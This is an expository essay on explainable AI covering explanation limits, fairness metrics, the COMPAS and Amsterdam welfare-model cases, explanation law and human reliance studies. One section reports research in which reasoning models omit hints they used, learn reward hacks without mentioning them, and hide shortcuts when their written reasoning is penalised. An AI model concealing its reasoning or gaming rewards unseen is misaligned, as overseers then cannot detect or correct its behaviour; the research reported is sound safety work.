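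An alternative is to change the input and run the model again. Suppose an engineer wants to know whether changing the pixels in a ten-pixel watermark by up to 5% changes a model's output by more than 1%. If the output can't change faster than the inputs do, about 20,000 runs will detect the effect over 90% of the time, with no false alarms. For a single input, the same formula gives a 92% chance of detection after five runs.

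In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) extend this result. They call an explanation informative if it narrows down how the model could behave on other inputs, beyond what the prediction already shows. They prove that gradients and counterfactuals are uninformative if the model could be any smooth function, and that SHAP values are uninformative if it could be any decision tree. For example, an applicant who learns that an income of £45,000 would have been enough can't infer that £46,000 would be, unless she knows something about how the score varies with income. The same explanations become informative once the user knows that the model is simple enough, for instance that its score changes slowly or that its tree is shallow.

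This supports Rudin for a different reason than the claim that explanations must be wrong. Explanations of complicated models can be true and still give people very little information. A bank could make its explanations more useful by also guaranteeing, for example, that the model's score never falls as income rises.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions to single inputs can fail even for extremely simple models when inputs are correlated, but that attributions to groups of inputs can succeed.

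### A weight on an input that predicts nothing

An explanation can be perfectly faithful to the model and still mislead people about the world. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) shows this with suppressor variables, which improve a prediction but carry no information about the outcome on their own.

Suppose a microphone on a patient's chest records the heartbeat y plus room noise d, and a microphone across the room records only the noise. The inputs are

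x₁ = y + d and x₂ = d

so the perfect model is x₁ − x₂ = y. It gives the room microphone a weight of −1, although the noise in the room is unrelated to the patient's heart. If heartbeat and noise vary independently and by the same amount, the chest microphone alone can account for half the variation in y. Adding the room microphone raises this to all of it.

Suppose y and d both average zero, and one patient has y = 2 in a room with d = 3. The chest microphone reads 5, the room microphone reads 3, and the model outputs 2. SHAP, treating the inputs as independent, gives +5 to the chest microphone and −3 to the room microphone. These numbers are faithful because the model subtracts the room reading. If someone muffled only the room microphone, the output would rise.

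Making the room quieter lowers both readings equally and leaves the output unchanged. But a doctor might wrongly conclude that noisy rooms are a sign of weak hearts, or wrongly reject the model because room noise has nothing to do with heart disease.

Haufe and colleagues give a more realistic example, in which a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age. Because normal blood pressure varies with age, a model may need age to work out whether a reading is high. They list many methods, including LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients and counterfactuals, that give importance to inputs like age in this example. Readable models have the same problem, as with the vaccination weight in Lipton's flu example. Choosing an inherently interpretable model therefore solves the faithfulness problem but not this one.

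Haufe and colleagues propose that a method should assign importance to an input only if that input is statistically associated with the outcome, and they consider this necessary for diagnosing models as well as for science. This requirement seems too strong for diagnosis. An engineer who wants to know which microphones the system relies on needs to see the weight on x₂, because the predictions will get worse if the microphone that supplies x₂ breaks.

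To interpret the weight correctly, the doctor needs to know that noise reaches both microphones but the heartbeat reaches only one. Karimi (2026), in *Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise*, claims more generally that explanation requires the true causal model, meaning the equations that determine each variable from its causes, together with the distribution of outside influences. Someone with this model could work out what the data would look like, what would happen after an intervention, and what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different.

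Karimi presents a proof that the true causal model is sufficient and necessary for answering the main questions people ask of explainable AI. But he defines an accurate and complete answer as one that matches the true causal model exactly, so much of the conclusion is already in the definition. People often need less than an exact match. To find out whether a higher income would change a bank's decision, a loan applicant needs only the bank's model, which the bank can run as often as it likes. She needs causal knowledge about borrowers only to find out whether a higher income would make her more likely to repay.

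### When a model writes out its reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Unlike a surrogate, this text comes from the model itself, and its earlier words affect the later ones. The reasoning can therefore be part of the calculation, but it can also leave out something that determined the answer.

*Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) presents models that explain themselves as a possible way forward, but warns researchers not to assume that the explanations are faithful. Many researchers had made that mistake with attention weights, which they took to show which words mattered to a network. But earlier layers can mix information from several words into one position, so a high weight there may reflect a different word.

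Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested written reasoning in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer, or an answer hidden in the question's metadata. If adding the hint made a model switch to the hinted answer, the researchers inferred that it had used the hint and checked whether its reasoning mentioned doing so. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. The reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so the omissions were not due to lack of space.

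The same researchers also trained models in six settings where an unintended trick earned a high reward. The models learned to use the trick on more than 99% of prompts, but in five of the settings they mentioned it in their reasoning less than 2% of the time, so someone monitoring only the reasoning would have missed nearly every case there.

These experiments tested 2025 models on tricks that require little reasoning. When a model can solve a hard problem only by writing down intermediate steps, it has to put more of its calculation into the text, which should therefore be more informative. The experiments are good evidence that something can influence a model's answer without being mentioned in its written reasoning, but weaker evidence that written reasoning is useless for monitoring.

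Training can also make the reasoning less faithful. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts, meaning ways of getting credit without doing the task properly, accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, which would have looked like progress to anyone who read only the reasoning. But the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

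This was an accident in one run, but a planned experiment had already produced the same pattern. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model for reasoning openly about cheating on coding tasks. The model kept cheating but hid its intent. A model can avoid such a penalty equally well by giving up the shortcut or by no longer mentioning it. Google cites the case as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. That policy removes one incentive to hide shortcuts, but the lower figure of 11.2% means the model was already leaving some of them out.

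## Does fairness require interpretability?

A model's written reasoning can leave out a hint that determined its answer. Similarly, an explanation of a loan decision could leave out the applicant's race even if race determined the decision. Anyone who suspects a model of discrimination therefore needs evidence beyond its explanations. How much of that evidence has to come from inside the model depends on whether they want to measure unfair outcomes, find the cause, or give a rejected applicant reasons.

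### Measuring unfair outcomes

Demographic parity requires a model to make favourable decisions at the same rate in every group. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, write it as

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b)

where Ŷ = 1 means that the model approves the application, and A is the applicant's group. Equalized odds compares only people with the same true outcome, Y:

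P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b, Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1

Equalized odds requires approval rates to be equal across groups among people who would repay, and also among people who would default.

Suppose a bank tests a loan model on 1,000 native-born and 1,000 foreign-born applicants:

| | Native-born | Foreign-born |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 800 | 500 |
| Would repay, and the model approves | 720 | 450 |
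| Would default | 200 | 500 |
| Would default, and the model approves | 40 | 100 |
| All approvals | 760 (76%) | 550 (55%) |

In both groups the model approves 90% of the people who would repay and 20% of those who would default, so it satisfies equalized odds. But it fails demographic parity, because it approves 76% of one group and 55% of the other.

A bank can test its model's decisions for fairness without knowing how the model reaches them. Demographic parity requires only the decisions and each person's group. Equalized odds also requires the true outcomes, which a bank rarely has for the people it rejected, and inspecting the model would not supply them.

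Data on group membership can also be hard to get, because European law restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnic origin. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* describes a 2026 amendment to the EU's AI Act that eases this restriction. Companies that build or use any AI system may now process such data when it is strictly necessary for detecting and correcting bias, though the amendment does not require them to look for bias.

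The two criteria conflict in this example because the groups repay at different rates. When a model satisfies equalized odds, the gap in approvals is

(0.90 − 0.20) × (0.80 − 0.50) = 0.21

The gap disappears only if both groups repay at the same rate, or if the model approves defaulters as readily as people who repay, which would make it useless. The groups also differ in how often approved applicants would repay, at 95% for native-born applicants and only 82% for foreign-born ones. Which of these differences matters most is a moral choice for the bank, and understanding the model better would not settle it.

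Fairness figures can also be misleading when groups are small, as Ferrara (2026) points out in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*. A rule of thumb from US employment law flags a group whose selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate. Suppose a model approves 60% of each of two groups in the long run. If an auditor samples 50 people from each, chance alone will trigger the rule in nearly one audit in five. With 1,000 people from each group, approval rates of 60% and 50% would pass the rule, although chance would almost never produce so large a gap. Ferrara recommends statistical tests that account for the size of each group.

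### Equal outcomes from unequal treatment

A model can satisfy an outcome measure and still treat people differently because of their group. Suppose a bank's model takes ten points off for foreign-born applicants who rent their homes and adds ten points for foreign-born applicants with a degree, but does neither for native-born applicants. If as many foreign-born applicants rent as have degrees, the changes cancel out on average and the two groups' approval rates may match. But a foreign-born renter without a degree still loses ten points because of where she was born.

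The bank could find this rule without reading the model, by changing the place of birth on each application and running the model again. That test fails if the model infers place of birth from something else, such as a postcode.

Ferrara describes a test that uses explanations to look for such indirect effects. An auditor computes Shapley values for every decision, then trains a second model to guess each person's group from those values alone. If it guesses better than chance, the first model treats the groups differently. This standard is very demanding, because a model can fail it even if the bank applies exactly the same rule to everyone. In a model that adds up points for each input, for example, a high income contributes more points than a low one, so the second model could often identify members of a richer group. Someone still has to decide whether income is a legitimate reason for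 the difference.

### The dispute over COMPAS

The best-known argument about a biased algorithm concerns both its results and how it produces them. In 2016 ProPublica compared COMPAS scores with later arrests for more than 7,000 people in Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who were not arrested again within two years, COMPAS had given a medium or high score to 44.9% of those who were Black but only 23.5% of those who were white. Northpointe, which sold COMPAS, replied that a medium or high score meant about the same thing for both groups, since 63% of Black and 59% of white defendants with such a score were arrested again.

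Neither side needed the COMPAS formula to make its case, and both could be right because they used different measures of fairness. A larger share of the Black defendants were arrested again, and when groups differ in this way, a tool that makes mistakes can't have both equal error rates across groups and scores that mean the same thing for each group.

ProPublica also used a regression, which Rudin criticises, to make a claim about how COMPAS works. In that regression, Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a higher score, after adjusting for age, sex, criminal history and later arrests.

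A small example shows how such a regression can mislead. Suppose a tool gives 9 points to anyone under 25 and 3 points to everyone else. Half of group A are 20 years old and half are 40, while everyone in group B is 30. An analyst who assumes that the score changes with age along a straight line would get

score = 12 − 0.3 × age + 3 × (1 for group A, 0 for group B)

This formula reproduces every score exactly. It also adds three points for belonging to group A, although the tool uses nothing but age.

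*The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (2018), which Rudin co-wrote, makes this argument about COMPAS itself. The researchers partly reconstructed the tool from its scores and found that it seems to depend on age in a way that ProPublica's analysis had not captured. Once they allowed for this dependence, they no longer needed race to explain the scores. This weakens ProPublica's claim about the mechanism, but it doesn't prove that COMPAS is free of racial bias, because a reconstruction from outside can be wrong too.

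Publishing the formula would show whether it uses race, but it would not change the gap in error rates, settle whether that gap is unfair, or show whether arrests are a good measure of crime. Huang and Grote (2026) note in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* that a tool that predicts from criminal records can penalise people from heavily policed communities.

Rudin is at least as concerned about unfairness to individuals. A data-entry mistake on COMPAS's long form could keep someone in jail without noticeably changing any group's average, so group measures would not reveal it. *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* lists people with significant criminal histories but low COMPAS violence scores. Data errors could explain these cases, or the formula might give those histories little weight. A defendant's lawyer can't tell which unless they can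 redo the calculation.

### Amsterdam's readable model

Amsterdam tried to build a welfare fraud detector that was both readable and fair. The model, Smart Check, picked out applications for investigators to examine. Investigators could demand bank statements from flagged applicants and visit their homes, but a flag did not mean automatic rejection. The most detailed account is Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The city gave the journalists its model and code, and ran their tests on the applicants' data because privacy law prevented it from sharing that data.

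The city chose an explainable boosting machine with 15 inputs, so officials could plot what each input contributed. None of the inputs was gender or ethnic background, though the designers knew that others could stand in for them. The training data came from past investigations, so the model could learn the caseworkers' biases too. For the original model, the journalists calculated four measures of fairness:

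| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants in the group | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants in the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who did not warrant investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those the model flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants fared worse on the first three measures, but Dutch applicants fared worse on the last because a larger share of the flags on their applications were mistakes. The figures imply that about 47% of the Dutch applications and 60% of the non-Dutch ones warranted investigation, which helps explain why the measures give different results.

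The city wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, so it chose to equalise the share of each whole group that the model wrongly flagged. In a trial on applications from 2021 and 2022, the original model failed this test. It was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as Western nationals. The model was more biased against vulnerable groups than the caseworkers' existing process.

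To correct this, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. It gave more weight to Western applicants whose cases warranted investigation and non-Western applicants whose cases did not, and less weight to the rest. This weakened the link in the training data between traits common among non-Western applicants and cases that warranted investigation. On the trial data, the retrained model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of both groups. But the correction widened the gap between full-time parents and people without children, as well as the gap in the share of flags that were mistakes.

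Between June and August 2023 the city used the corrected model on all incoming applications. It now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. It also led to more investigations, although the chance that an investigation would find a problem barely changed. In late November the city announced that it would shelve the pilot.

Lighthouse Reports can explain part of the failure. More than half of the training cases warranted investigation, while caseworkers had normally flagged only about 7% of people, so the city had probably set the score needed to flag someone too low. The reversed bias is harder to explain, even though the model was readable.

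According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, the city spent hundreds of thousands of euros, hired consultants and consulted a council of welfare recipients, who sharply criticised the project. The failure is strong evidence that a readable model can be biased in ways its developers don't foresee. It is not an argument against readable models, because a black box trained on the same data might have done no better. The city discovered the bias by counting mistakes in each group before and during the pilot.

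### Finding the cause of a gap

Developers can't learn what to change just by counting a model's mistakes. The bank model that approves 76% of native-born applicants and 55% of foreign-born ones could be relying on payment records or on postcodes. If an explanation shows that postcodes account for much of the gap, the bank can retrain the model without them and measure accuracy and fairness again. This is the strongest argument for interpretability in fairness work, although the bank could also find the cause by removing one input at a time.

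Researchers often claim much more. Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues (2023), in *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI*, reviewed 175 articles and found seven recurring claims. Some articles assert simply that explanations make AI fairer. Others are more specific about what people can do with explanations:

- report whether a model is fair by a formal measure
- find the sources of unfairness
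- reduce unfairness
- judge fairness for themselves
- regard a model as fairer
- apply their own ideas of fairness

Deck and colleagues conclude that many of these claims are vague, lack a moral justification, or credit explanation methods with abilities they don't have. For example, making a model seem fairer is a benefit only if that impression is accurate. In one study they quote, explanations that helped people understand a biased distribution made them see the system as less fair, which is what a useful explanation should do.

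A low importance score for race or sex does not prove demographic parity, though it is often taken as proof. Nationality had no importance in Amsterdam's model because it was not an input, yet the model flagged 53% of non-Dutch applicants and 35% of Dutch ones. Other inputs can carry the same information. The groups may also differ in the outcome being predicted, in which case a bank that wanted equal approval rates might have to use group membership deliberately.

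Removing sensitive inputs can even make a model less fair. Suppose students from rich families retake an entrance exam until they score 1,200, while students from poor families can afford to sit it only once. A poor student who scores 1,200 may then be better prepared than a rich one with the same score. A model can allow for this only if family income is one of its inputs. Otherwise, it has to treat the two scores as equal. A developer who sees that the model uses income and automatically removes it would put the poor student at a disadvantage.

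The choice of what to predict can also cause unfairness. Huang and Grote mention a case in which developers used healthcare costs as a measure of healthcare needs. Suppose one group has less access to care, so less is spent on its care at the same level of illness. A model could then predict costs perfectly and still understate that group's needs. Someone who reads the model would see how it predicts costs, but would notice the problem only by asking whether costs were the right target.

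Explanations can also make a discriminatory model look fair. Deck and colleagues therefore treat explainable AI as one tool among many for improving fairness, and ask researchers to state which method helps which people with which kind of fairness.

### Telling people that the AI may be biased

Even if the developers leave a biased model in use, the people who receive its advice might correct for the bias if someone tells them about it. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, tested this with 48 laypeople in the United States. Each participant decided whether to grant parole to people described in profiles adapted from the COMPAS data. The researchers had altered the profiles so that race and sex were unrelated to criminal history.

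Each participant made 8 decisions alone, 16 with an AI's recommendation, and 32 with a recommendation and a chart. The chart showed how biased the AI was towards an ethnic group and how much each input contributed to the bias.

The study used no real AI. The researchers balanced the recommendations so that they favoured no race or sex and were right only half the time, and generated the charts with random numbers. This let them control what participants saw, but the charts contained no real information about the advice.

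Gaps between races and between sexes were smaller on most measures when participants had the charts than when they decided alone. Accuracy stayed at about 60% in all three conditions. The evidence that the charts did better than unexplained advice was weaker, and the abstract describes that improvement as marginal.

The unequal numbers of decisions are a serious problem for this result. The researchers measured bias as the size of the gap between races for each participant, ignoring its direction. With only four profiles of each race, denying parole to one more Black than white candidate creates a gap of 25 percentage points. With 16 of each, the same difference creates a gap of about 6 points. Chance therefore produces larger gaps when people make fewer decisions. The last column of this table gives the average gap that an unbiased person would show by tossing a coin for each decision:

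| Condition | Decisions | Participants' average race gap in parole denials | Coin-tosser's average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 8 | 27.1 points | 27.3 points |
| AI advice | 16 | 18.8 points | 19.6 points |
| AI advice and bias chart | 32 | 14.4 points | 14.0 points |

The two columns are nearly identical. Daish and colleagues ran a simulation before the experiment and judged that the unequal numbers would not make a significant difference, but this calculation suggests that the imbalance could explain the whole decline. The experiment is therefore very weak evidence that the charts reduced racial bias. A better experiment would give participants the same number of decisions in each condition and use advice from a model whose bias was real.

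Participants also rated the system less usable with the charts, at 65 out of 100, compared with 76 when they decided alone. They correctly identified how biased the AI was 65% of the time and whom it was biased against 60% of the time.

### What the law requires

A bank could have equal error rates across groups and still owe a rejected applicant an explanation. In the EU, Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a fully automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects, with exceptions such as when a contract requires the decision. In those cases, people can generally request human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 lets them ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

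Lawyers long disagreed about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation. The phrase "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached" appears only in Recital 71, part of the GDPR's introductory text, which is not legally binding. Wachter and colleagues argued in 2017 that no binding right existed.

The EU's highest court ruled on 27 February 2025 that people refused a contract because of an automated credit assessment are entitled to an explanation. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, describes the case. An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her credit standing insufficient. Under the ruling, the company that made the assessment has to describe the procedure and principles it "actually applied", so that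 the customer can understand which of her data it used and how.

Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because most people could not understand it. The court suggested that a company could tell the person how far different data would have led to a different result. This is close to the counterfactual explanations that Wachter and colleagues recommended. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must show the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

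The ruling does not require companies to use inherently interpretable models. But the words "actually applied" make it risky to rely on a surrogate that matches a model's outputs by a different calculation. They also rule out justifications that need not have affected the decision, which the ISO/IEC draft allowed.

Article 86 of the AI Act extends the duty to some decisions that a human makes with an AI's help. It covers high-risk uses listed in an annex to the Act, including credit scoring and hiring. As *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out, a person who faces a legal or similarly significant effect can ask the organisation that used the system to explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision.

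The start date of this right is uncertain. The Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026. The amendment that the Future of Privacy Forum describes postponed the rules in Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3, until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the annex. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on a literal reading it has applied since August 2026. But the postponed sections include the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so a company could argue that people can't use the right until those rules apply.

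US law has required reasons for credit decisions since long before modern machine learning. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that rejects an application must send an adverse-action notice that either gives the specific main reasons or tells the applicant that she can ask for them. The reasons must be factors the lender actually considered, and it can't just say that she failed to reach the qualifying score.

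The official commentary on Regulation B suggests a way to choose which reasons to report. The lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for all applicants, and report the factors on which she fell furthest below it. SHAP makes the same comparison when a model adds up separate contributions. A lender can read the reasons directly from a readable points system, but needs a method that identifies them accurately if the model is a black box.

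An adverse-action notice might list "too many missed payments" as the reason. The applicant still can't tell from the notice how many fewer missed payments would have been enough, or whether the lender judged her correctly.

### Using an explanation to contest a decision

Someone who wants to overturn a decision needs different information from someone who wants to do better next time. Huang and Grote call the second aim recourse. A rejected job applicant seeking recourse might learn that one more internship would have earned her an interview, and then complete another internship. To contest the decision, she has to show that the employer should not have rejected her. Huang and Grote count a decision as contestable if she has enough evidence of a possible error to trigger a review, even if she can't yet prove the error.

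A single counterfactual is unlikely to serve for both recourse and contesting a decision. For recourse, it must involve something the applicant can change, such as her experience. For contesting a decision, the most useful counterfactuals often involve things she can't change, such as her race or age, because employers generally may not base decisions on these. Suppose Kenji would have got a job with another year of experience, and would also have got it if he were white. Software that searches for the smallest change might report only the missing year. Huang and Grote argue that Kenji should be able to use the other counterfactual too, even if race was not the main reason for his rejection.

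Someone would have to look for that counterfactual, and the employer has little incentive to do so. The search can also be long. A model might reject a Black woman who would still be rejected if she were white or if she were a man, but who would be accepted if she were a white man. Changing her race and sex separately would miss this. With five yes-or-no characteristics that the employer is not allowed to use, there are 31 combinations of changes to check.

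Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, are more pessimistic about whether an explanation can show that a model misjudged a particular person, a question they consider separately from discrimination. Suppose an applicant learns that someone almost identical to her would have got the loan. If the two should receive the same decision, the model has made a mistake about one of them, but perhaps the other person should have been rejected.

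Similar proofs exist for LIME and for Anchors, a method that finds conditions under which a model's output rarely changes. If one of these explanations conflicts with a sound intuition, such as that a higher income should not hurt an applicant, the conflict shows only that the model is wrong about some case similar to hers. Most models are wrong about some cases, so the bank has little reason to reverse its decision.

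Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that would give the bank a better reason. The simplest is an error in the applicant's data. For instance, she can prove that the bank had the wrong income and ask it to run the model again. She needs to see her data and be able to test corrections to do this, but she doesn't need to see the model.

A student whom software accuses of cheating could also contest the accusation with evidence that the model didn't use, such as her drafts and handwritten notes. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that taking extra evidence into account can't increase the expected number of wrong decisions, provided the decision-maker uses it optimally. In practice, a bank has no model for arbitrary new evidence, so a person would have to judge it.

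They also want people to know whether equally good models disagree about them. Suppose a bank trains 100 models that differ only in the random choices made during training, and 70 reject an applicant while 30 approve her. Either the 70 or the 30 are wrong, depending on which decision the available information supports, so a model picked at random has at least a 30% chance of misjudging her. This is a good reason for a human to review her case. But it doesn't mean that her rejection has a 30% chance of being wrong, because if the information supports rejection, all 70 models that rejected her were right.

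Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR may already entitle people to much of this evidence, because the right to contest a decision would mean little without it. The Dun & Bradstreet ruling does not go that far. They accept that companies would have to train extra models, consider more evidence and risk revealing trade secrets.

Both papers recommend letting people test a limited number of changes on the model themselves. Kenji could then ask what would have happened if he were white, without relying on the employer to volunteer the answer. This works for a black box too, so people can contest some decisions without anyone understanding the model. But Kenji has to know which questions to ask, and the employer or an outside body has to guarantee that he is testing the model that rejected him.

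With a published rule list, he could see at once that no rule mentions race, and his lawyer would not have to test 31 combinations. But he would need the employer's figures for each group to find out whether the rules still reject people of his race more often.

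## Do explanations lead people to trust AI when they should?

Kenji's lawyer would read the rules to challenge a decision already made. Developers also hope that explanations will help earlier, when a doctor or loan officer must decide whether to follow a model's recommendation. DARPA's 2016 goal was for users to "appropriately trust" AI systems, which is different from trusting them more, because an explanation that increases people's trust in a model that is often wrong does harm.

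### Measuring reliance

Trust is an attitude, so researchers usually measure it by asking people how much they trust a system. Reliance is what people do with the system's advice. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) defines over-reliance as accepting wrong advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Appropriate reliance means accepting correct advice and overriding wrong advice.

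Suppose a loan officer gets 100 recommendations to approve or reject loans, 80 of them right and 20 wrong. Since there are only two options, she decides correctly whenever she overrides wrong advice.

| | Correct advice followed (of 80) | Wrong advice followed (of 20) | Correct decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 68 | 8 | 68 + 12 = 80 |
| With explanations | 72 | 12 | 72 + 8 = 80 |

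With explanations, she agrees with the model 84 times instead of 76, but her decisions are no better. She rejects 10% of the correct advice instead of 15% (less under-reliance), but follows 60% of the wrong advice instead of 40% (more over-reliance).

Explanations can raise people's accuracy without helping them tell good advice from bad. If explanations had raised both of her acceptance rates by ten percentage points, to 95% and 50%, she would have made 86 correct decisions. She would have gained only because she accepted more advice and most of it was good. With a model that was right 40 times in 100, the same change would lead her to make two fewer correct decisions.

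Researchers therefore need to report separately how people respond to correct and wrong advice. A study that gives people only correct advice can't measure over-reliance, a limit that *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* acknowledges.

Agreement also doesn't show that the advice had any influence, because the person might have reached the same answer alone. One solution is to ask for an estimate before and after the advice. If u₁ is the first estimate, u₂ the second and m the model's prediction, then

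weight of advice = |u₂ − u₁| / |m − u₁|

If a loan officer puts the risk of default at 10%, sees that the model predicts 30% and settles on 25%, the officer has moved 15 of the 20 percentage points toward the model's prediction, which gives a weight of advice of 0.75. Someone who ignores the model scores 0, and someone who adopts its prediction scores 1.

### Apartment prices

A readable model ought to make mistakes easier to notice, because people can see the calculation. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. The model used either two inputs or eight. Some people could see how much each input added to the price, while others saw only the prediction. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions,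 except that the two models gave different predictions for one unusual apartment.

People who saw the workings of the two-input model were the best at predicting its output. But in the first experiment, with 1,250 participants, they followed its predictions no more closely than people who were given the eight-input model as a black box. On ordinary apartments, both groups would have done better on average by accepting their model's prediction.

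The last apartment in the test had one bedroom and three bathrooms. Both models added $350,000 per bathroom without adjusting for this odd combination, so their prediction was far too high. People who could see the $350,000 figure corrected the prediction less than those who couldn't. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical US levels, gave the same result.

The researchers suspected that the extra numbers distracted people from the apartment itself. In their third experiment, they asked people for their own estimates before showing them the model, and people who saw its workings corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, some participants also saw a note pointing out that the apartment was unusual, and the gap in correcting mistakes between people who saw the model's workings and people who saw a black box essentially disappeared.

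The participants were laypeople, and an estate agent who used the two-input model every day might have noticed the problem. But the experiments are strong evidence that people can miss a model's mistakes even when its formula is short and visible.

### Agreement with right and wrong advice

Several earlier experiments had found that explanations improved people's decisions, but the AI in them was much more accurate than the people. In one, people judging whether hotel reviews were fake were right 51% of the time on their own and 75% with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right 87% of the time. Anything that made people agree with the AI more often would have improved their decisions, whether or not they understood it.

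In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) removed this advantage by choosing questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law-school entrance test. One group worked alone. The others saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and most of them also saw an explanation, such as the words in the review that most influenced the answer.

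On beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence reached 89%. Those who also saw an explanation reached 88%, a difference that could easily be chance. On the other two tasks, explanations also brought no significant improvement over showing the AI's confidence.

For beer reviews and logic questions, much as in the loan officer's case, the explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Book reviews were a partial exception. When the AI was wrong about those, people did about 5% better with explanations than when they saw only the AI's confidence, possibly because they found most of its mistakes easy to spot.

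Unfaithful explanations can't be the whole problem, because human-written explanations of the reviews did not significantly improve on those from LIME. Bansal and colleagues also showed people the case for both answers whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but they still had to find the right answer themselves, and their overall accuracy did not improve significantly.

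### Clinicians and a biased model

Clinicians should be better than laypeople at recognising a strange explanation. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read about patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. About half of the clinicians, chosen at random, saw heatmaps along with the AI's predictions.

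For three of the cases, the predictions came from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one such model, which gave patients aged 80 or over a high likelihood of pneumonia. Its heatmaps highlighted bones instead of lungs, because bone density indicates a patient's age.

| What clinicians saw | Change from their 73.0% accuracy without AI |
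|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with heatmaps | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heatmaps | −9.1 points |

The heatmaps reduced the 11-point loss caused by the biased model by about 2.3 points (95% interval −2.7 to 7.2). They may have helped, but the interval excludes a benefit large enough to cancel the loss.

These heatmaps correctly showed that the biased model used the bones. But a clinician had to notice the highlighted bones, realise that the model was estimating age, and conclude that its prediction was worthless for this patient. A sentence saying that the model relied mainly on age might have worked better, but this experiment did not test one.

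Explanations have added little in other medical studies too. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with AI predictions, and 88.5% with both predictions and saliency maps. The gain from adding the maps was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight of its studies, about one in six, as having a low risk of bias.

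### Results from many experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64, where g is the difference between two groups in standard deviations). But they did worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95% interval −0.39 to −0.07). Explanations from the AI made no significant difference.

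What mattered more was who was better at the task. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). One experiment used the same set-up for several tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

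Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI. This would make expertise more useful than an explanation, at least when the expert is still better than the model.

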